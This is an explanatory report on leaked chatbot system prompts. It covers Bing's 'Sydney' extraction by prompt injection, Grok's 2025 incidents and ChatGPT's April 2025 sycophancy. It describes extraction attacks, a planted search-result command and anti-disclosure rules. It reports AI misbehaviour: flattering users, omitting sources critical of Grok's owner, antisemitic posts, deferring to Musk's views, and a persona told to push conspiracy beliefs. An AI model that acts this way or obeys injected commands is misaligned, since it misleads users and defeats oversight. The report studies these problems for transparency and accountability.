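# Leaked system prompts as evidence of how companies steer their chatbots

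## What system prompts are and how they become public

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation to tell an AI model how to behave in a product. Developers train a large language model to predict the next word across large amounts of text, which produces a general model that can draft a sonnet, debug a program or answer a question about tax. A company uses a system prompt to turn that model into a shop assistant or a search engine by giving it a name, a job, a tone and usually a list of things to avoid. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), a study of 407 system prompts, calls the system prompt the "standing instruction layer" that reaches the model before the user has typed anything.

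Users normally do not see the system prompt. The operator, the company that configures a model for a product, may have trained the model itself or may rent it from another firm. An airline that runs its help desk on Anthropic's model Claude is an operator, and so is Anthropic when it runs the Claude app. Operators have some good reasons for secrecy. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept in *AISPA*, an audit of prompts from 88 commercial products, that secrecy protects design work and makes a product harder to attack. But it also leaves users unable to tell whether the operator has told the model to be truthful, to withhold something or to keep them talking. Journalists, researchers and officials therefore read leaked prompts as evidence of steering, which here means any deliberate choice by a company that shifts what a model says.

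### How the text reaches the model

A chatbot conversation appears on screen as an exchange of messages, but the model receives something closer to a single transcript, which the product's software assembles anew for each reply. The system prompt comes first, followed by any injected instructions, which the software adds during the conversation, for instance with search results or a retrieved help page. The user's message comes next, and the model continues the transcript by writing an answer. The order can vary, since search results often arrive after the question that prompted the search. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists the inputs for one product: the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and the "metaprompt", Microsoft's word for a system prompt.

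The model receives system messages, user messages and search results as text, so it needs some way of ranking them by origin. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. The model searches the web, and one result contains a planted command to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. System messages have the highest privilege in this scheme, followed by user messages and then search results, so the model should report the score and ignore the command.

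OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as orders. But it also notes that operators can inject text into a conversation. An instruction that arrives mid-conversation may therefore come from the operator, and a reader who has only the system prompt won't see it.

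### The layers of steering

| Layer | What the company does there | What a leaked prompt shows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes the model's habits and limits before any product uses it | Very little |
| System prompt | Writes standing instructions for one product | The text, whole or in part |
| Injected instructions | Adds text during a conversation | Only what was present at the moment of capture |
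| Outside filters | Screens messages and replies with separate software | Nothing, unless the prompt happens to mention them |

Training limits what an operator can do. OpenAI has hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. The system prompt is attractive because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, a company can change it instantly by editing a few sentences, with no retraining. Their example is Claude's prompt, which Anthropic changed within months from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic sexual or violent material.

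Filters sit outside the model. In Bing, Microsoft ran separate classifiers over search queries, chat messages and generated replies. When one flagged something, the product could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search. Microsoft also capped the number of exchanges in a chat after finding that very long sessions drifted from the intended tone. A user who sees a refusal cannot tell whether training, the system prompt or a filter produced it, so the company may still have steered the answer even if a leaked prompt contains no matching line.

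Most leaked texts show only what a company told one product, but occasionally a leak reveals material used in training. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of Claude's values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full text, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

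### An invented example

Suppose an online shop for kitchen goods gives its support bot this system prompt:

1. You are the support assistant for Harrow Kitchen.
2. Answer questions about orders, deliveries, returns and repairs.
3. Look up the order before answering a question about it.
4. Never ask a customer for a password or a full card number.
5. If an item is faulty, offer repair or store credit. Do not mention refunds unless the customer asks for one.
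6. Keep answers under eighty words and do not use bullet points.

The line about passwords protects the customer, the line about refunds benefits the shop, and the line about length concerns only formatting. The rest of the prompt defines the chatbot's job.

A customer writes that the kettle she bought ten days ago no longer heats, and asks what she can do. The shop's software finds its returns page and adds it to the conversation. According to that page, a customer with a faulty item may choose a repair, store credit or, within thirty days of purchase, a full refund. With all six lines in place, the bot answers that the shop can repair the kettle for free or give her store credit. If the shop deletes the refund line, the bot answers that she can have a free repair, store credit or her money back, and that she has twenty days left to claim the refund.

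Both answers are accurate. Nothing in the shorter one would make her suspect an omission, and comparing notes with another customer would not help, since he would have received the same advice. The prompt would reveal the omission but not the shop's reason for it. Askell and colleagues discuss an airline whose prompt says "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The airline may simply not want passengers to mistake a chatbot's remark for an authoritative forecast of delays, though the instruction looks like concealment when read without context. Anthropic wants Claude to follow restrictive instructions when a legitimate business reason is plausible, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The kettle shop's instruction is harder to excuse because the obvious reason for it is to save money on refunds.

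A real model might mention the refund anyway, and it would take experiments to find out how closely models follow such lines. Real prompts are also far longer. Patsakis and colleagues found that prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Their automatic classifier put about 58% of the words across the whole collection under tools and procedures and about 5% under safety policy. These proportions are rough, since the classifier got 35 of 48 passages right in a small check, but they suggest that a commercial prompt containing the refund line would probably also contain much more text about things like search tools and file formats.

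### Routes to exposure

Users obtained most of the leaked prompts in circulation by extraction, which means getting a model to repeat its own system prompt. This is possible because the prompt is part of the transcript that the model is continuing. Developers often add a line forbidding disclosure, with limited success. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that more than 80% of applications on each platform studied revealed content from their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included this kind of defence. Of the leaked texts, 1.6% contained access secrets, such as private keys to other services, and 2.9% contained developers' personal details.

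Other prompts become public without anyone talking to the chatbot. A company may leave the text at a web address that needs no password, or include it in the code of a web page or app, where anyone who opens the file can read it. Lin and colleagues cite prompts, exposed in August 2025, for several personas of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

Internal documents leak too. The same audit describes internal Meta guidelines that became public that month and had permitted the company's chatbot personas to engage children in conversations described as "romantic or sensual". Such a document is strong evidence of what a company was prepared to allow, but weaker evidence of what any model received, because guidelines are not a system prompt and the company may have applied them through training, through filters or not at all.

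Some companies publish at least part of their system prompts. xAI keeps a public record of edits to some of Grok's prompts, and Anthropic posts the core prompts of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company releases one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not release the versions for other chats. OpenAI has instead promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders would need to see the messages to check that promise directly.

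### Bing's "Sydney" instructions

Prompt leaks began before most people had used a chatbot. In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a typed request could override earlier instructions to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Willison named this weakness prompt injection, and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts of the writing assistant Notion AI, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

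Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot, on 7 February 2023. The next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to recite its instructions. They first gave it the code name Sydney, then forbade it to disclose that name, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Much of the rest was unremarkable, such as instructions to be informative, to respect the copyright in books and song lyrics, and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. One rule that Willison (2023) quoted barred Sydney from writing jokes, poems or other creative content for influential politicians, activists or heads of state. Another required it to refuse requests to see or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

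At first, nobody outside Microsoft knew whether the text was genuine. A model asked for its instructions can invent a prompt that does not match the real one. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that all of the text might be hallucinated or out of date, and Liu conceded that a date in it looked odd, though the chatbot kept repeating similar wording. On the Thursday, another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the list by a different method, which was good evidence, though not proof, that the text was genuine.

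Liu's original request had stopped working by Friday, but he soon found another that worked. On 14 February Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were real. She called them "part of an evolving list of controls", which is hard to reconcile with the word "permanent". In remarks that the technology site BGR also carried, the company explained that Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat experiment. By April Microsoft was openly describing the metaprompt in general terms, and gave as an example an instruction to communicate in the user's preferred language.

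### The community archives

In February 2023, people shared the Sydney text through screenshots on Twitter and posts on Reddit. Volunteers have since collected leaked and published prompts in public community archives, most of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Patsakis and colleagues merged four of these archives in the summer of 2026 and had 407 files from 62 companies after removing material that was not a prompt. Only 31 of the files were official releases, all from Anthropic. The archives overlap, and 66 files fell into 29 groups of near-duplicates. Lin and colleagues used six archives, including three of those four.

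The volunteers' motives are mixed. The maintainers of *System Prompts Leaks*, one of the larger collections, cite transparency and research, but they also recommend the texts to people who want to write better prompts. The collection covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, among others, and keeps old versions so that readers can follow the changes. Such collections contain only what volunteers are able to get and interested in getting. Lin and colleagues warn that the archives probably over-represent products with easily extracted prompts or technically minded users, so a product's absence doesn't show that its instructions are harmless.

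### Three questions for every case

A leaked prompt raises the questions of whether the text is real, whether it is complete, and whether it changed what the product did. For Sydney, only the first has a firm answer, because Microsoft confirmed the text. Completeness is less clear. Liu recovered the standing instructions, but search results and earlier messages also went into each reply, and Microsoft's filters were never part of the prompt.

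The leak is itself evidence about the chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft had told the chatbot to keep its code name and rules secret, but it revealed both a day after the launch, so at least those instructions failed. We can't tell from the list alone how well the others worked. The French telecoms company Orange makes the general point in *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model’s Responses* that knowing what a system prompt contains is not the same as measuring its influence on the answers. Measuring that influence requires asking the same model the same question with and without the line, as in the kettle shop example.

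## Grok in 2025: political instructions found by users

Elon Musk owns both xAI, the company behind Grok, and the social network X. Grok has its own app and website, and anyone on X can tag @grok in a post to get a short public reply. Because many of its answers are public, strange ones spread quickly. Musk had promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, which gave users a reason to look for political instructions. Three times in 2025, xAI blamed Grok's political behaviour on text in its prompts.

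### February: sources on Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and within days users were sharing answers in which it said that Donald Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and engineering lead, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The company quickly added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, as The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported. Grok had also described Musk as the biggest purveyor of misinformation.

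By 23 February users had also found an instruction relevant to Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes how users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its "thought process", which revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credited the screenshots to an X user known as Wyatt Walls.

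The instruction told Grok to disregard certain evidence, but did not require it to praise Musk or Trump or to deny anything. Users would find this omission as hard to notice as the kettle shop's silence about refunds, but this one protected the reputation of the company's owner. The instruction did not work completely, as Walls still got Grok to mock both men for what they posted, possibly because the model had learned about them in training, which an instruction about sources does not undo.

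Babuschkin confirmed the instruction the same day. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation because "they thought it would help", and that xAI had reverted it once users pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. His statement establishes that the text was real, but he is the only source for who wrote it and why. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder reported that a review before a larger update had missed the change.

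*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Babuschkin as saying that the system was "working as it should" and that he was glad xAI was keeping the prompts open. In a post he later deleted, he said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. He had a point, since a company that hid its prompt better might have kept the same instruction for months. But "open" then meant only that Grok would usually recite its prompt to someone who asked. The prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok accidentally including the text in ordinary answers.

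When The Decoder repeated the misinformation question in April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both now answered that the largest source was difficult to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control. A change in the search results could also explain the answers, since the test used few questions, but chance is unlikely because the two models answered consistently. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more transparency about such controls.

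### May: "white genocide" and the move to GitHub

On 14 May 2025 the @grok account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball pitcher's pay, a picture of a dog and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document it. Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim that white South African farmers face a genocide. Czopek notes that there is no evidence for this claim.

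Some replies did not endorse the claim. The answer about the pitcher called the claim "highly debated", cited reports of farm murders, and added that South African courts and officials had described the idea as imagined. The change evidently made Grok bring up the subject more reliably than it controlled what Grok wrote about it.

Grok gave users and reporters incompatible explanations. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reported an answer in which Grok blamed xAI. But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Grok told CNBC xAI had not programmed it to promote the claim. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci obtained what Grok presented as the text of the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against relying on that text because chatbots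 invent such things.

Grok's behaviour alone could not identify the cause either. Platformer recalled Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic released in 2024 as a demonstration. Anthropic had amplified the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought the bridge into love stories and advice on spending ten dollars. It behaved much like Grok, though no one had instructed it to mention the bridge. Grok's behaviour had started suddenly and clumsily, which was a better reason to suspect a hasty edit to its prompt. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also pointed to the prompt.

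xAI confirmed this theory late on 15 May. At about 3:15 the previous morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's X account, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that the person had circumvented its review process, but it did not name the person or quote the instruction. It restored the earlier prompt and promised a stricter review, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

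That week Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews and suggested that political interests might have manipulated the figure. This answer remains unexplained. The Decoder thought it might be a side effect of the unauthorised change, because the text that Tufekci obtained included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. However, the prompts that xAI published afterwards also described Grok as "extremely skeptical", as The Verge noted in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. If the restored prompt already contained that wording, the ordinary instructions are as plausible a cause as the unauthorised change.

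The GitHub release of 16 May covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, its DeepSearch function, a feature that explains posts on X, and the @grok bot. It also let readers check earlier leaks. The archive page *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) contains a text that a user had extracted by 4 May, nearly two weeks before xAI published anything. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the official file in Chinese translation. The first lines of the two texts list the same abilities in almost the same order, so the user had extracted the real prompt, at least for that opening.

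The official file also shows that the prompt is a template, which a user could not easily learn by extracting it. Some lines are conditional. xAI's software includes the sentence about searching the web only if search is switched on, and the lines about memory only if memory is switched on. Two users can therefore receive different prompts from the same published file, and an extracted text may lack a line because of the user's settings.

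### July: the published lines and the hidden ones

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. xAI then added lines to the published prompts instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Czopek dates the change to the holiday weekend. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, dates it to Monday 7 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Verge reported the new wording that Monday, before the worst posts appeared.

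On Tuesday Grok began posting antisemitic material on X. It linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the person best suited to deal with the supposed problem, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. The X account it tagged appeared unrelated to her, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time that day.

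Many people connected the posts with the new lines. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. But xAI blamed different sentences in the thread it published at the end of the week, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full. The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code "upstream" of the bot had accidentally added old instructions to what the bot received, and that these remained active for 16 hours. It stressed that the underlying language model had not caused the problem and that no other service using Grok had been affected.

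Most of the appended instructions look harmless. They told Grok to mention news related to a post, avoid stating the obvious, leave out links and reply in the language of the post. xAI looked for the harmful ones by running what it called "ablations", removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. It identified three lines: one described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect a post's tone and context, and a third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said that together these lines led the bot to match any hatred already in a thread to keep users engaged.

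| Instruction, shortened | In the published prompts? | In the set appended by mistake? | Blamed by xAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims | Yes, from July | No | No |
| Assume that media viewpoints are biased | Yes, from July | No | No |
| Be "extremely skeptical" | Yes, from May | Yes | No |
| Do not fear offending the politically correct | No | Yes | Yes |
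| Reflect the tone and context of the post | Not established | Yes | Yes |
| Reply like a human and keep it engaging | Not established | Yes | Yes |

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was not in the history of xAI's published prompts. For 16 hours, then, anyone who checked GitHub for Grok's instructions would have read an incomplete text. The shared phrase "extremely skeptical" fits xAI's claim that the appended set was an old version of the bot's instructions, since a later draft could well have kept some sentences and dropped others.

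The timing partly supports xAI's account. If the published lines had been live since the weekend and were enough to produce the posts, the posts should have started earlier. This argument is weaker if Hansen's Monday date is right, because the two changes then took effect within a day of each other. xAI's explanation that the bot copied the tone of hostile threads also fits Musk's remark that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which fits the explanation less well.

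The published lines are also hard to clear of blame. xAI wrote that its software had *appended* the old instructions, so the bot presumably received them along with its current prompt. If removing an old line stops the bad replies, that line was needed, but it might not have been enough without the published ones beside it. In its thread, xAI described no test of that combination and gave no figures. Outsiders could not repeat the work because they had neither the full text the bot received nor the software around it. xAI also quoted the prompt loosely, attributing to it an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, words that do not appear in the thread's own list.

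xAI deleted the appended set, reran the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. Its treatment of the line about politically incorrect claims was less consistent. Willison noticed that the company had removed it from Grok 3's prompt, apparently in response to the scandal, but had left it in the prompt of Grok 4, the model that it launched on 9 July. The updated instructions kept it with a stricter condition, that claims must rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. They also extended the warning about bias from the media to users of X. Keeping the line is at least consistent with xAI's diagnosis that something else caused the posts.

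### Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinion

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up what Musk thought before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he paid for an account and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his X posts on the subject, before it answered "Israel".

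To check whether another hidden instruction explained this behavior, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, which it readily recited, and then for the full instructions for its search tool. He found no mention of Musk in either. The closest was an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. He also thought it unlikely that xAI was concealing something, because the prompt allowed Grok to discuss its instructions when a user asked. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since the bot on X had just spent 16 hours following instructions that were missing from the public record.

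Willison guessed that the model had combined two facts. The prompt opened by identifying it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. He suggested that when a question asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked for the views of the people behind it. A reworded question supported this guess. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran several general searches and produced a long comparison of arguments, although the question demanded a one-word answer. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own past statements instead and then answer "Palestine".

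These were only a few trials, and Grok's answers vary, but other users' reports were consistent with them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) described similar searches for questions about abortion and US immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

xAI soon agreed with most of this. By 13 July its prompt contained a developer's comment that relying on the public statements of Grok's makers was not the desired policy for "a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Two days later the company explained that Grok, asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". A related fault concerned its surname. Grok had none, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme.

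xAI's immediate remedy was to add instructions to Grok's system prompt. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, found the edits on GitHub. One required Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another barred it from trusting outside sources about its own identity. xAI named Musk in the first edit to reduce his influence, but a reader who didn't know the history might take his name as a sign of favouritism, as it had been in February.

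The episode suggests that steering can be hard to find by reading prompts. The visible prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. If Willison is right, the behavior came partly from the prompt's routine statement of who had built the model and partly from training. Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended it, so it may not have been deliberate steering. Either way, a user asking about Gaza could get an answer shaped by the owner's opinions.

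In June 2025 Musk had also tried to influence Grok's training directly, by asking X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that Covid vaccines had killed millions of people and that second-hand smoke is not real. The published prompts cannot show whether Grok was trained on any of these replies.

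### Whether xAI kept its promise to publish

Doubts about the repository first arose within two months. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, reported that it would not show its system prompt. Willison at first took this as a retreat from openness. He later added that a display fault might be hiding the text, and that what others had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search, but it was impossible to tell. He urged xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because its manual process was inadequate.

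Outside assessments in the following months were more favorable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies, credited xAI in November with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. By then the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot and the feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI placed before instructions from outside developers who used its models. The institute found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. However, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, noted that xAI added instructions against misuse, apparently in late August, but published them on GitHub only later.

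xAI's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, shows that the prompts repository was last updated on 18 November 2025. The company was still updating other public projects there on 10 September 2026, almost ten months later. Grok's instructions are unlikely to have stayed the same for all that time. *System Prompts Leaks*, a volunteer project, lists a prompt for Grok 4.2, a model that is missing from the institute's inventory of the repository. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

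It is harder to establish whether the official files matched what users received. There is some evidence that they did in 2025. Besides the extracted Grok 3 prompt from May, an archived file called *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025) contains the line about Grok's identity that Willison found in xAI's edits. It lacks three words that xAI later added to that line, which fits the file's date. But a volunteer could have copied the text from GitHub, in which case the match would not show what users received. Patsakis and colleagues compared official prompts with leaked ones only for Anthropic. For the newer Grok models, there may be no official text to compare with an extracted prompt.

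xAI's formal policies do not fill the gap. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) listed what it might publish for the sake of transparency: reviews of its own compliance, benchmark results, figures on its internal use of AI and staff surveys. System prompts appear in the document as a safeguard that instructs models to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users, but not among the things to publish. The next version, from xAI (2026), again treats them as a safeguard and contains no promise to release them. Both documents deal mainly with severe risks, so they do not withdraw the promise of May 2025. They leave it resting on a post on X.

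In its 2025 framework, xAI also describes a different kind of openness. It argues that putting its models on public platforms such as X, where anyone can comment on them, makes their operations transparent. That was true of the July posts, since users could see within hours that something had gone badly wrong. Being public would have helped much less in February, when the instruction concerned sources, because readers would never have known that any were missing.

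The events of 2025 support Babuschkin's defence of open prompts, but xAI later fell short of it. Access to the text let users find the February instruction, reporters describe the July lines before the antisemitic posts, and Willison show that the obvious explanation for Grok 4's searches was probably wrong. This depended on the published text being current and complete. It did not meet that condition for 16 hours in July, when Grok had hidden instructions, and the repository has not met it for most of 2026.

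### Official reactions

After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Poland raised the chatbot's offensive comments about Polish politicians with the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of its content for insulting President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. In March 2026, X was investigating further racist posts by Grok, and regulators in several countries were increasing their scrutiny, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

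No regulator is known to have used Grok's prompts as evidence. An official who objects to an insulting or hateful post can point to the post itself and has little need to prove which line of the prompt produced it. Prompts would matter more in a case about intent or concealment. For example, in February 2025, when Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting body, DOGE, Walls suggested that an instruction shielding Musk and Trump from criticism might raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. The leaked line would show what someone at xAI had told Grok to ignore, but not that they had acted for the government. To test Babuschkin's account that an employee acted alone, an investigator would need xAI's internal record of who changed the prompt, who approved the change and when it went live.

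## Flattery and personas: instructions on how to treat users

The Grok instructions that caused trouble in 2025 mostly concerned politics and the company's owner. Companies also tell chatbots how warm to be with users, how readily to agree with them, and whether to play a character. These instructions are harder to judge, because a shop or a bank has good reasons to want a friendly chatbot, but the same friendliness can mislead users or be used to exploit them.

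### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

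Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI soon announced a first fix. He wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an "antidote". Simon Willison asked whether anyone had captured the system prompt before and after the change. A user called Pliny, known for getting chatbots to break their rules, had extracted both versions, and Willison (2025) published the differences between them.

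OpenAI removed a passage about adapting to the user over a conversation, including the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." It added instructions for ChatGPT to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Willison at first presented the old prompt as the cause of the sycophancy. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The phrase had seemed to be the cause because a chatbot that matches the mood of an angry or grandiose user will probably end up agreeing with him. OpenAI had also deleted the phrase, and one of its employees had blamed the system message.

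OpenAI attributed the sycophancy mainly to training. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this could happen. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

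OpenAI called this an early assessment, but there is reason to believe it, because it is more embarrassing for the company than blaming a badly worded sentence would be. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company overruled them because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests behind that decision specifically tracked sycophancy. The newsletter Interconnects also pointed out that OpenAI had changed the model itself as well as its prompt.

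| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI changed | Would a leaked prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the retrained model | No |
| Late on 27 April | Edited the system prompt | Yes |
| From 28 April, over about 24 hours | Restored the previous model | No |

The leaked prompts captured only the middle step. They show that OpenAI intervened between the two captures, and the new wording shows what it was trying to correct. But the wording doesn't reveal what made the model flatter people, because an instruction against flattery can restrain a model whatever the cause. OpenAI used the prompt because it was quick to change, while restoring the old model took about a day. If the deleted line had been in the prompt long before the problem began, as observers reported, it is also a poor explanation for the sudden onset.

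The recovery is just as easy to misread. A day after McLaughlin's announcement, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge suspected that the flattery came from training, but credited Pliny with revealing exactly what OpenAI had modified to return ChatGPT to normal. By then OpenAI was also replacing the model. Anyone who compared ChatGPT's answers on the Friday with those on the following Wednesday would have seen the combined effect of both changes.

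The old line may still have made things worse. A model that has learned to please people might take an instruction to match their mood further than its predecessor did. Testing this would require running the old and new models with each of the old and new prompts and comparing the answers. OpenAI's two accounts describe no such test, and ChatGPT's users could not run it themselves because they could not choose the model version or the prompt. A dated public record of the prompts would at least have shown how long the line had been there. Willison wished OpenAI would publish its prompts, as Anthropic does, so that people would not need to extract them.

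OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter people by accident, then deliberately edited the system prompt to counter the flattery. The company also promised to keep refining its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A later ChatGPT prompt that forbids flattery may therefore reflect a lasting policy, and isn't proof that the problem has returned.

### Grok's "crazy conspiracist"

Grok lets users choose among characters and modes that change how it talks. On 18 August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* revealed that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for many of them. The exposed personas included Ani, a romantic anime character, as well as a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The text was in the website's code, so readers need not worry that the model invented it.

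The code did not show which prompts were already in use. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* described several of the characters, including the conspiracist, as prototypes that might soon reach consumers. But months earlier, *Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the release of Grok 3, had listed voice modes called "unhinged", "romantic" and "conspiracies". Grok also had a Conspiracy Mode when the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested it between November 2025 and January 2026. xAI was evidently offering a conspiracy persona both before and after the leak, though not necessarily with the leaked wording.

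The prompt began by giving the character a "wild" voice and calling it "a crazy conspiracist". The character spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan, watches videos from the conspiracy site Infowars, and is suspicious of everything. The prompt also included the line that most people would call the character a lunatic, "but you sincerely believe you are correct". The passage ended with the instruction "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." According to 404 Media, one persona's prompt contained an explicit instruction to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

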